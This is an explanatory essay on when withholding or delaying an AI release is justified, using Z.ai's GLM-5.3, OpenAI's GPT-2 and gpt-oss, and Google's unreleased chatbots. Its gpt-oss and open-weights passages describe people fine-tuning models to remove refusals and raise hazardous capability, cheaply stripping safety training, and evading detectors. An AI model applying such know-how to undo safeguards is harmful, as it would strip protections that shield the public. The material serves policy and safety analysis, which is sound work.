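# When Withholding or Delaying an AI System Is Justified

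## What withholding and delaying an AI system mean

Withholding an AI system means not making a finished system available to the public, whether or not the developer sets a date to reconsider. Delaying a release means postponing it until a particular date, or until a test result or safeguard is ready. AI developers do both, and they also limit who may use a system or refuse particular customers. Supporters call such decisions responsible, while critics have called them cowardly, backward or self-serving, or have suspected developers of trying to escape scrutiny.

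A developer typically has to decide whether to withhold or delay a model at the end of training, when the ability that makes it valuable also makes it dangerous. The Chinese company Z.ai faced this choice in August 2026 with GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find security flaws in software. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai credited its GLM models with finding more than 2,400 flaws, some of them in the Linux kernel. Maintainers can use such findings to repair their software, but intruders who learn of a flaw first can use it to break in. Z.ai delayed releasing the model for two weeks while it ran safety tests, and let only selected security partners use it during that time.

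A capability is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. Developers can rarely remove the harmful uses and release the rest. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, pointed out that many ordinary research goals, once achieved, can also be used to cause harm. For example, a system that converses convincingly can support people or manipulate them at scale.

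### What a developer can hold back, and from whom

The central part of an AI system is its weights, the numbers learned in training that turn an input into an output. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes access to the model itself from access to components that help outsiders analyse its risks, such as training data and evaluation results, and components that help them rebuild it, such as training code and a detailed technical paper. Ovadya and Whittlestone added ideas for harmful uses to the list, because publicity alone can give a fraudster the idea of, say, cloning a voice for a phone scam.

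A developer can also withhold individual functions of a system. Z.ai gave only vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3's most sensitive features, which are used to exploit flaws, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

A developer also decides who may have each part of a system and for what purposes, and Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) noted in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that these decisions may change over time. The developer can give access to everyone, to anyone who asks and passes a case-by-case check, or only to organisations that an auditor has cleared. Restricted access means that selected users work with a system that the developer continues to run. Selective refusal means that the developer supplies the system generally but turns away certain customers or uses.

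Withholding or delaying a system only partly determines who ends up using it. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes release from access, which also depends on money, skill and ease of use. A university group may be able to download a very large model for free but lack the computers to run it, and a simple interface can let a malicious user with little technical skill use a model.

### Timing

Ovadya and Whittlestone set out five options for when to release:

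- Immediate release.
- Timed release, in which the developer sets a date and others use the interval to prepare. Information security has long worked this way: whoever finds a flaw gives the maker time to repair it before publishing.
- Periodic evaluation, in which the developer holds the system back and reassesses the risk at intervals, for example every two months, in light of progress on defences.
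- Release triggered by an event, such as another group's replication of the same technology.
- Staged release, in which the developer publishes successively more powerful versions, on a fixed timetable or as outside events allow.

The options for withholding or delaying a system differ in how much they bind the developer. With a timed release, the delay ends on a set date, but periodic evaluation can delay release for years if every review concludes that the system should still be withheld. If the developer waits until someone else replicates the system, the least cautious competitor determines the release date. Staged release has the advantage of producing evidence from real use as access expands.

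"Staged release" now also covers admitting successively wider groups of users. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) describes a developer that first offers a model through its own servers, looks for dangerous features, and publishes the weights only if confident that little risk remains. Z.ai's plan combined a timed release of the weights with restricted access until then. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary guardrails with the standing policy of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws.

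A staged release can also fail. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only on its own servers, but according to Solaiman, someone leaked the weights 12 days later.

### From fully closed to fully open

Solaiman arranged the options along a gradient of six levels. The examples below show how developers first released each system, between 2018 and 2022.

| Level | What outsiders can do | Example |
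|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Read whatever the developer chooses to announce | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Use the versions released so far | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Type requests into the developer's own application | Midjourney |
| Cloud-based or API | Send requests from their own software, and sometimes adapt the model | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Run and modify the model, without necessarily seeing its training data | Meta's OPT-175B |
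| Fully open | Obtain every component, including data and code | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

An API (application programming interface) lets one program send requests to another. The staged level doesn't quite fit this scheme, since it describes a timetable and the other levels describe a state of access. The seven-level table in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, omits it. One of the seven levels is for customers who may fine-tune a hosted model, that is, train it further on their own examples.

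At the closed end, outsiders may not even know that a system exists. The developer may still be using it every day in its own work, which is called internal deployment.

### Why hosted access is reversible and open weights are not

When a developer hosts a model, the weights stay on servers it controls. Users send requests over a network and receive only the answers. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, noted that after release the host can still update the safety filters, monitor usage, revoke a customer's access or shut the system down. The developer loses all of these powers over a copy that someone has downloaded. Models whose weights anyone can download are called open-weight models.

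Websites that distribute models can remove the files, which hinders casual misuse, but a determined person can find a saved copy. A provider that hosts a model can also fix a fault for every user at once, while a publisher of open weights has to rely on users to install the new version. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back after release.

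People who download a model can also remove its safeguards. The literature review in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who spent less than $200 on computing to undo the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B. That model is old, but Tse and colleagues judged that off-the-shelf safeguards still typically fail against the range of changes a downloader can make. Filtering hazardous material out of the training data resists such changes better, although a user can still supply the missing information when using the model.

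Hosting a model lets the developer respond to any misuse the developer notices, but it does not prevent all misuse. Researchers have stripped protections from a closed model through its developer's own fine-tuning service, and some attacks need only ordinary queries. Cutting off an abusive customer also does not recover what the customer has already obtained.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. Suppose that fraudsters deceive 200 people a month with the writing software they have. A developer releases a new model, most of the fraudsters switch to it, and the number of victims rises to 210. Even if the new model wrote the messages that deceived 150 of them, its marginal harm is 10 victims a month. Marginal benefit is calculated the same way, so a model that replaces an equally good tool adds little benefit.

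Kapoor and colleagues turned the idea into an assessment procedure with six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists. The assessor specifies the threat, establishes the existing risk and the existing defences, presents evidence of the added, or marginal, risk, considers how hard it would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. When Kapoor and colleagues applied this procedure to studies of seven kinds of misuse, including biological weapons and scams, they found that most of the studies did not clearly assess marginal risk. Also in 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended building the capacity to monitor them and to act.

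Those conclusions concern the models of 2024 and rest on missing evidence rather than evidence of safety. Open-weight models now trail the most capable closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

This measure has weaknesses too. Assessors need to agree on a baseline, which Zhang noted is often difficult. Small increases also add up. If each of five successive releases raised the number of monthly fraud victims by 5 percent, every developer could call its own contribution minor, but the total would still rise from 200 to about 255.

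Other developers' decisions also change the baseline. Gipiškis and colleagues observed that if another company releases an equally capable model without restrictions, malicious users can turn to that one. Commey (2026) argued in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that withholding delays only those who lack such a substitute.

### The general case for restraint, and its cost

The simplest argument for waiting is probably that some releases can't be undone. A developer that publishes a model's weights too early may have no remedy, while one that holds the model back a month too long loses a month of benefits. Where the possible harm is severe, that difference can justify some delay even if the harm is unlikely.

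Delay also gives other people time to prepare. Ovadya and Whittlestone described an "access ratchet": once a technology is easy to use and has proved profitable for wrongdoers, its spread is very hard to undo. Their example of slower spread was Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's facial expressions in live video. Its creators did not share the code, and three years later nobody had turned the technique into an easy-to-use product. The example is suggestive at best, since nobody can observe what would have happened if the creators had published the code.

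*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) presents a mathematical model of cybersecurity in which attackers and defenders both gain from the same AI. An equal gain in capability speeds up the attacker more, because the attacker only has to turn a flaw into a weapon, while the defender has to build and test a repair. Giving defenders the AI first for a limited period, called a defender-first window, offsets this advantage. The result depends on estimates that the researchers elicited for the model, and it supports controlling the order of access over withholding the system entirely.

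A delay also gives developers time to test. Because anyone can retrain an open-weight model, Tse and colleagues held that developers should fine-tune their own model for harmful tasks before releasing it, to learn the worst it can do. Zhang quoted the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. So a delay until named tests are complete has an end, but a delay until the developer has proof of safety may not.

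Withholding or delaying a system also means forgoing its benefits. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so groups without that much money depend on what others release, for instance to adapt a model to a minority language. Restrictions can also hinder defensive security work. Axios reported that when Hugging Face investigated a breach of its systems in 2026, it used the earlier model GLM-5.2 because the guardrails on US frontier models had blocked the work.

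Restricting a model also means fewer outsiders can test it. Some research on how models work requires the weights, and when a company retires a hosted model, others can no longer reproduce results from it. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists lost transparency and slower safety research among the drawbacks of government restrictions, and a company's own restrictions can have the same effects. Publishing the weights makes some kinds of scrutiny possible, but as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged, it does not guarantee that anyone will carry them out.

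Withholding an AI system concentrates power. The people with access gain an advantage over everyone else, and the developer decides who those people are. Tse and colleagues argued that access for vetted researchers and auditors preserves many of the benefits of openness. But it preserves them only in part, because a developer that chooses its own examiners can exclude those it finds inconvenient.

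### Whether a decision is justified, and why the developer made it

Whether a developer was right to withhold a system depends on the likely harm, the available substitutes, the benefits lost, and what the developer could reasonably have known at the time. The developer's motive is a separate question that requires different evidence, about what the people in charge wanted. Disputes about withholding often confuse the two questions.

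Solaiman noted that developers may withhold the components needed for replication because of competition, intellectual property or misuse. Keeping training code private hinders rivals and malicious users equally, so outsiders cannot tell from that act alone which of them the company had in mind. The motive is also unclear in Solaiman's timeline, where large companies increasingly closed their more powerful language models after GPT-2. More powerful models may need more safeguards, but more large companies were also able to build such models and keep them closed.

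Whether Z.ai was justified in delaying GLM-5.3 is a separate question from why it did so. The evidence on justification includes how well the model finds and exploits flaws, whether attackers had equivalent tools, and what the partners could learn in two weeks. The evidence on motive is thinner. Z.ai announced the delay together with high scores for the model's hacking ability, so the warning was also good publicity. Tse and colleagues presented the release as an example of sound practice, but Z.ai co-developed their framework, and three of the framework's contributors work at Z.ai. These interests don't make the delay wrong, and even sincere fear would not justify it if every attacker already had an equivalent tool.

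A company's motive still matters for judging what it will do next and how far to believe claims that outsiders cannot check. Motive matters most when critics accuse a company of avoiding scrutiny, which means keeping a system from outsiders so that they cannot test, criticise or regulate it. Such a company would give much the same public reasons as a cautious one, so outsiders have to tell them apart by conduct they can observe.

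## OpenAI's delayed release of GPT-2 and gpt-oss

OpenAI has delayed publishing the weights of a language model on safety grounds at least twice. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2 but withheld the full model until November. In July 2025 it postponed gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, and released them about three weeks later than planned. Anyone can now download the weights from both releases, so outsiders can examine the models that had worried the company.

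### What OpenAI withheld in February 2019

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text taken from 8 million web pages. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the full model had 1.5 billion parameters (learned weights), more than ten times as many as its predecessor. It set records on several language tests, including LAMBADA, where the task is to supply the last word of a passage. It scored 63 percent on LAMBADA, compared with the previous record of 59 percent and human scores above 95 percent.

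By later standards the model was weak. OpenAI reported that a user typically needed a few tries to get a good sample. Even on subjects that the training text covered heavily, such as Brexit, only about half the samples were reasonable, and the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. Still, OpenAI called the quality of the text unprecedented, and it listed four ways in which people might abuse it:

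- writing misleading news articles
- impersonating others online
- automating abusive or fake posts on social media
- automating spam and phishing, that is, messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money.

People could already do all of these by hand. OpenAI's worry was that a model would make them cheaper and allow more of them.

OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model's weights, training data and training code. It published a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text with it. OpenAI described the decision as an experiment and wrote that it was not sure the decision was right. It expected that some researchers would be able to reproduce the model, but hoped the delay would limit how many groups did so at first and give researchers time to discuss the consequences.

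In February, OpenAI set no release date and promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, so it was withholding the model subject to review. It did not announce a staged release until May.

### The four stages

According to Solaiman, OpenAI released four sizes of GPT-2 over nine months. The parameter counts below are OpenAI's final figures. Its earliest posts gave 117 million and 345 million for the two smallest versions.

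| Date in 2019 | Largest public version | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Samples of text from all four sizes, part of the training data, and a first analysis of how to detect GPT-2's text |
| August | 774 million | Technical report and a standard legal agreement for sharing unreleased models |
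| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A detector and its test results |

The date of the last stage comes from Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019).

In May, OpenAI explained how it had decided that the second version, with 355 million parameters, was safe enough to release. It had considered how easily different users could produce coherent text, how much human work this still took, how soon others might publish something similar, and how much demand there was for good uses. It judged that many groups could already train an equally capable model. This was an argument from marginal risk, although OpenAI did not use the term.

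OpenAI also gave selected partners the two larger versions before the public had them. By August it had agreements with four research organisations. Cornell University studied whether people believed the model's text. A centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon built tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still recognise text from fine-tuned versions of the model. OpenAI said that month that it planned to release the full model within a few months, but that misuse of the 774-million-parameter version or a partner's findings could change the plan.

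### What the studies of readers and detectors found

The Cornell researchers Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain asked people whether news articles were credible. In one group, 72 percent judged the GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real *New York Times* articles. A person had generated the samples and periodically picked some to show to readers, to imitate a disinformation operation of the time. The 72 percent therefore reflects the combined work of a person and a model. It is a poorer guide to what the model could have done unattended, which matters more for automated spam or abuse.

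Cornell researchers also surveyed people about text from different versions of GPT-2 and gave each version a credibility score out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the full model. That seems fair, but the scores give less support to the August release of the 774-million version, because most of the increase in credibility came with that version. OpenAI's post announcing the August release also described the Cornell findings as a reason for more caution. Neither that post nor the one announcing the full release gives the number of people surveyed.

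The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist Islamist and anarchist texts, and the resulting models could produce propaganda for each ideology. This showed that an extremist group could adapt the model, but not that any group had done so or would have gained much by it.

OpenAI built a detector by training another language model, RoBERTa, to tell GPT-2's output from the web pages in the training data. The detector identified about 95 percent of the text that the full model produced. OpenAI did not consider this good enough to rely on the detector alone. In August it had estimated that a system in real use would need to be 99.9 to 99.99 percent accurate.

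The difference between a detector that is right 95 percent of the time and one that is right 99.9 percent of the time is larger than it looks, because people write most of the text on a typical website. Suppose a site receives a million posts and a model wrote 10,000 of them. A detector that is right 95 percent of the time about both kinds of post would correctly flag 9,500 machine-written posts, but it would also flag 49,500 human ones, so about five in six of its flags would be wrong. A detector that is right 99.9 percent of the time would flag 9,990 machine-written posts and 990 human ones.

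Larger versions of GPT-2 produced text that was harder to detect, and fine-tuning made detection harder still. But detectors became more accurate and robust when OpenAI trained them on the larger versions' text. OpenAI therefore gave detection as a reason for publishing the full model, because people who build detectors need text from the model they are trying to detect. The argument has some force, although OpenAI had been publishing samples from the full model since May, about 250,000 for each combination of model and settings. The weights also let detector builders generate text with new settings or after fine-tuning, as an evasive user would. OpenAI acknowledged that publishing the detector would also help such users evade it.

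### What monitoring found about misuse

By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It had found people discussing GPT-2 as a possible aid to spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or cases of it being used that way. It added that it could not be aware of every threat.

We cannot tell from this finding whether the delay was necessary. Until November the public had only the smaller versions, so the lack of observed misuse could mean that the delay had worked, that the danger had been slight from the start, or that OpenAI had missed the misuse. OpenAI could not monitor downloaded copies, so it had to look for signs of misuse elsewhere, and it had just concluded that GPT-2's text was hard to recognise.

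### How others replicated the model

OpenAI withheld GPT-2's training data but explained that it had collected web pages linked from the discussion site Reddit, keeping only links that had earned at least three points from other users. It also described GPT-2 as a direct scale-up of the earlier GPT. A group that wanted to build its own version therefore needed engineers and computing power more than it needed undisclosed information.

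By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of the original. As far as OpenAI knew, nobody had yet published a copy of the full 1.5-billion-parameter model.

Some groups able to release such models had also held back. The AI company Hugging Face decided against releasing a large GPT-2. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI kept the large versions of their own text generator, Grover, private while they studied how to detect its output. AI21 Labs, a start-up, published only a 345-million-parameter version of its model, which it noted was the same size as the public versions of Grover and GPT-2.

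These decisions are probably the best evidence that the delay had any effect. OpenAI could not stop a well-equipped group from building the model, but several such groups followed its example and withheld theirs, and for a while people without that equipment had no access to one. The evidence is limited, since OpenAI compiled the list itself and some of these groups might have withheld their models anyway.

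Others released larger language models between August and November, but OpenAI kept to its schedule, saying it wanted to provide a test case of a complete staged release. It had given a different reason in February. Once comparable models were available, withholding GPT-2 probably did little to prevent deception, and the last weeks of the delay served mostly as a demonstration.

### The objection that the warning was publicity

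Critics charged that OpenAI had used the warning to advertise its model, and critics raised the same objection in 2026 when Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI's critics also complained that outsiders could not check a model whose weights were closed. The two complaints support each other because calling a text generator too dangerous to release implies that it is unusually good, and in February 2019 outsiders could not test either claim on the full model.

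The February announcement partly supports the charge. OpenAI presented the warning alongside record test scores and hand-picked samples, although it disclosed that it had picked them and said they were fairly typical. The section on its release strategy ended with an invitation to apply for jobs.

Opinion on the decision was divided. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a fast.ai essay published the next day, set out a case for release, a side it said had received little careful attention so far, but did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have released the model. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company. It responded to the argument that society had already lived with faked images since Photoshop by arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make, and that people had never relied so heavily on social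 media to learn what was true.

In its three posts about the release, OpenAI partly answered the complaint that outsiders could not check its claims, but not the charge that it was seeking publicity. Anyone could run the smaller versions, and from May anyone could study the full model's output. Selected researchers could work with the full model. Outsiders could therefore test how convincing the text was and how well software could recognise it, but most could not find out what the full model would do after fine-tuning. For that, they had to rely on Middlebury and Austin, two partners that OpenAI had accepted. The public could not check the original scores until November.

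OpenAI may well have delayed GPT-2's full release both to attract attention and out of caution. If it had wanted only attention, it would have had little need to organise nine months of studies afterwards, or to publish results that made its own detector look inadequate. But the studies also kept GPT-2 in the news, so they do not prove that caution was a motive.

Delaying GPT-2 seems justified, at least for the first months, because OpenAI did not know how much harm the model would do and could not have recalled the weights once they were released. It also gave researchers smaller versions to work with, so the delay held back their work only moderately. The case for the delay is much weaker after others had published larger models, and there is no record of it preventing a particular harm.

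### The two delays of gpt-oss

After GPT-2, OpenAI did not release another open-weight language model for more than five years. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, reported that the company released one in two sizes on 5 August 2025. Goldman also gave a reason for the release other than safety or science: OpenAI wanted to stop being on the "wrong side of history" while keeping its most valuable technology private.

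OpenAI had planned to release its open-weight model in June. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, then announced a short delay because of "something unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* (2025). He did not link this first delay to safety, and his explanation was too vague to check.

The second delay came on 11 July, days before the new launch date. Altman wrote on X that OpenAI needed time to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, and that he did not know how long this would take (Gizmodo, 2025). He added that nobody can pull weights back once they are out. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes Aidan Clark, who led the research, making the same point about the model in the words "This one can't be deprecated". OpenAI can deprecate, or retire,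 the models it hosts.

Many people could run the models on their own hardware. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model runs on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one on machines with as little as 16.

### What the worst-case study measured

Developers of open-weight models had often tested whether a model, as released, refused dangerous requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI considered this inadequate because anyone who downloads a model can train the refusals away. Instead, they tried to make the larger gpt-oss model as dangerous as they could, as an attacker might, and measured the result. They called this method malicious fine-tuning, and OpenAI published the study with the weights.

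OpenAI's researchers assumed a skilled attacker who could spend at least a million dollars on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They also gave this hypothetical attacker OpenAI's training software, which real attackers would not have.

OpenAI first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe requests by rewarding it for complying with them. The model then refused almost no such requests, and it did no worse on a difficult science test. The safety training of gpt-oss would therefore not stop someone who downloaded the model and had the resources to do the same.

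The second step was to increase the model's abilities in biology and cybersecurity. In biology, the researchers trained it to search the web and answer specialist questions, and had it look for errors that another model had planted in laboratory instructions. In cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, practice puzzles in which a player breaks into a prepared system. They left out a third field, AI systems that improve themselves, because they judged gpt-oss to be far from dangerous there.

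OpenAI interpreted the scores using its frontier safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. Under the framework, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3, one of its hosted models, to be below High in both biology and cybersecurity. If fine-tuned gpt-oss did no better than o3, that would suggest it was below High too. A High rating in biology was a real possibility, since OpenAI had recently begun treating ChatGPT Agent as High in that field.

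| Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's four tests and worse on three; about equal on average on tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Worse on the puzzles; neither model completed a simulated network attack without hints |
| Other open-weight models | Generally the strongest; about 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 on SecureBio's tests | Not compared |
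| Human experts | Better at some written questions, worse at finding errors in laboratory instructions | No experts tested |

Fine-tuning improved the biology scores substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing. It made little difference in cybersecurity. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as managing its time badly or giving up too early. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75 percent of them. They thought that so many attempts would deter an attacker trying to stay hidden on a live system, but not one searching published code for flaws.

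Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what open models already offered. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open model already scored at or near the level of the released version of gpt-oss without web search. They acknowledged that the results were noisy.

The researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to make it more harmful but did not fine-tune the rival models, which could probably have been made more harmful too. The comparison therefore exaggerates the harm that gpt-oss added, which favours release. The case for release is weakened, however, by the researchers' fairly small training sets and simple tools. A determined attacker might do better, for example by teaching the model the hazardous biology that OpenAI had filtered from its training data. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for steps in an attack,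 so it is unclear how well the scores reflect the danger of real attacks.

The researchers also advised developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, because small increases from successive open releases could add up to the High level.

### What outside reviewers changed

OpenAI asked outside groups to review the study before it ran the final experiments. One was METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI reported adopting nine, while METR counted eight as adopted and one as partly addressed.

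OpenAI corrected ProtocolQA, the test of finding errors in laboratory instructions, because an earlier version had overstated how well models performed, and then retested all the models. It also added the training material with planted errors, so that the fine-tuned model had practised a task like the one in the test. METR cared about this test in particular because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts. OpenAI also stated more clearly what resources it assumed an attacker would have, and reported separate results for a model changed only so that it no longer refused requests, which helps readers see whether a low score reflects inability or refusal.

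OpenAI did not give METR clear criteria for when a model counts as High. It first described the decision as a holistic process. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it had preregistered internal thresholds for biology and chemistry, but it did not disclose the thresholds, the reasons for them or the procedure for registering them. METR hoped OpenAI would open them to outside scrutiny in future.

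The outside review was narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess the model as a whole or judge whether OpenAI should release it. The test transcripts METR received came from a different OpenAI model, o4-mini. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its published account. METR says its conclusions stayed the same, but it removed a comparison with an earlier draft of the study because OpenAI considered the draft confidential.

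OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group made the final decision that gpt-oss was below the High threshold. The decision looks reasonable given the published scores, and METR's part in it makes the method more credible. But OpenAI set the threshold, ran the tests, judged the result and wanted to release the model.

### Which delay outsiders could check

While the delays lasted, outsiders could learn far more about GPT-2 than about gpt-oss. OpenAI had named the harms it feared from GPT-2 and published smaller versions of the model. It later published samples from the full model and figures from its partners. A sceptic could build a detector or survey readers, and with enough money could train a copy. During the July delay of gpt-oss, the public had little more than short posts from Altman and Clark. The people who knew more had signed agreements or worked for OpenAI.

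It remains unclear which tests OpenAI still had to run on 11 July. Its later publications do not list them, and Wallace and colleagues do not mention the delay. The limit of 14 business days for reviewers' recommendations would fit a delay of about three weeks, but METR does not give the dates of its review. OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons for the delay. Two of the rival open models in the study, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, came out after SecureBio had finished its tests, and a company facing new competitors might welcome extra time. There is no direct evidence that this was OpenAI's motive.

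After release, outsiders could check OpenAI's decision on gpt-oss better than its decision on GPT-2. For gpt-oss, OpenAI had asked whether a capable attacker could fine-tune the model to the High level, and had outlined how it tested this. It kept its fine-tuned versions and some of its data private, but a laboratory with enough computing power can run a similar experiment on the published weights. In 2019, OpenAI named no credibility score or detection rate that would have stopped the final release of GPT-2, so even with complete access to the model, outsiders could not determine whether it had met a standard. The gpt-oss decision did have a standard, but its thresholds are secret, so a laboratory that obtained higher scores than OpenAI could not tell whether OpenAI should have withheld the model under its own rules.

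## Google's and Anthropic's unreleased chatbots before ChatGPT

OpenAI eventually published both models it had delayed, but Google was more reluctant to release its chatbots Meena and LaMDA, which it announced in 2020 and 2021 and kept from the public for years. Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in spring 2022 and also kept it private at first. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the end of March 2023 both Google and Anthropic had begun releasing their own chatbots.

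### How Google explained its refusals

Google described its chatbot Meena in January 2020. *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020) reports that the model had 2.6 billion parameters, 1.7 times the capacity of GPT-2, and was trained on 341 gigabytes of social media conversations. The researchers asked crowd workers whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. "I don't know", for example, usually makes sense but isn't specific. Meena averaged 79 percent on the two measures, and people averaged 86 percent.

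The workers had to mark a reply as not making sense if it seemed factually wrong, but neither measure covered bias or harm. Adiwardana and Luong wrote that Google was not offering outsiders a research demonstration because of the challenges of safety and bias. They also said Google might release the model itself in the coming months, so at that point Google presented the decision as a possible delay. MIT Technology Review's *Google says its new chatbot Meena is the best in the world* called vetting the model "probably a good thing", citing Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting racist and misogynistic abuse within hours of its release in 2016.

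Meena's developers wanted a limited release like GPT-2's. Google's leaders refused because the chatbot did not meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness, according to former product manager Gaurav Nemade. He was quoted in *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, Fox Business' reprint of a March 2023 *Wall Street Journal* report. Nemade did not say which tests Meena had failed or what result would have been good enough.

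Daniel De Freitas, who had started the project, and Noam Shazeer, who joined later, gave the chatbot more data and computing power, and the team renamed it LaMDA. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented it in May 2021 by playing two prerecorded conversations in which it answered questions as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. Google warned in its announcement, *LaMDA*, that such models can absorb biases, mirror hateful speech and repeat misleading information, and that people can misuse even a carefully trained one.

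De Freitas and Shazeer asked Google to give outside researchers access to the chatbot and to build it into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month. Later they also asked for a public demonstration. Google tried LaMDA in Assistant internally, but its executives would not approve a public one. Pichai asked the two researchers to stay but did not promise a release. They left in late 2021 and founded Character Technologies, which released its own chatbots the following year.

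Google also considered releasing a version of LaMDA in May 2022. Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had concluded that the chatbot was sentient, said Google dropped the plan after his conclusions caused controversy inside the company. Google later fired him, saying his concerns lacked merit and he had broken its data-security policies. If Lemoine's account is right, Google dropped this release at least partly because of an embarrassing dispute rather than a test result.

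### Google's mixed motives

Fox Business cites current and former employees who said that executives feared for Google's reputation and for its search advertising, which brought in most of its parent company's nearly $283 billion in revenue in 2022. These fears overlapped with concern for the public, since a chatbot that gives wrong medical advice can harm both the user and the company. But a company that cares mainly about its reputation will hold back a harmless but embarrassing product, and may release a harmful one once its competitors have.

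Critics also suspected Google of avoiding scrutiny. Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, said the company fired her in late 2020 after she refused to retract a paper on the risks of models like LaMDA. Google denied firing her and said the research was not rigorous enough. When Google presented LaMDA five months later, Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, accused the company of trying to stifle such criticism while planning the announcement (quoted in AI Now Institute, *Google made AI language the centerpiece of I/O while ignoring its troubled*).

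Outsiders could not test LaMDA in 2021, so they had to rely on Google's account of its strengths and faults. This does not show that Google kept the chatbot private to prevent outside testing. The dispute with Gebru is evidence about how Google treated internal criticism, and executives worried about the company's reputation would have had reason to refuse a release anyway.

### How Google acted after ChatGPT

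At a Google meeting in December 2022, soon after ChatGPT appeared, an employee asked whether the company had missed an opportunity, since it had already had LaMDA for a while. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, answered that the company had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk", Entrepreneur reported. Pichai told staff that Google needed to be "bold and responsible", according to Newsio (2022).

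The same month, Google's leaders declared a "code red". Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) reprints a Bloomberg investigation based on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers. It reports that Google scored products for launch readiness in several categories. After the code red, Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told her team that products would still need 100 percent in areas such as child safety, but that 80 or 85 percent might be enough on fairness.

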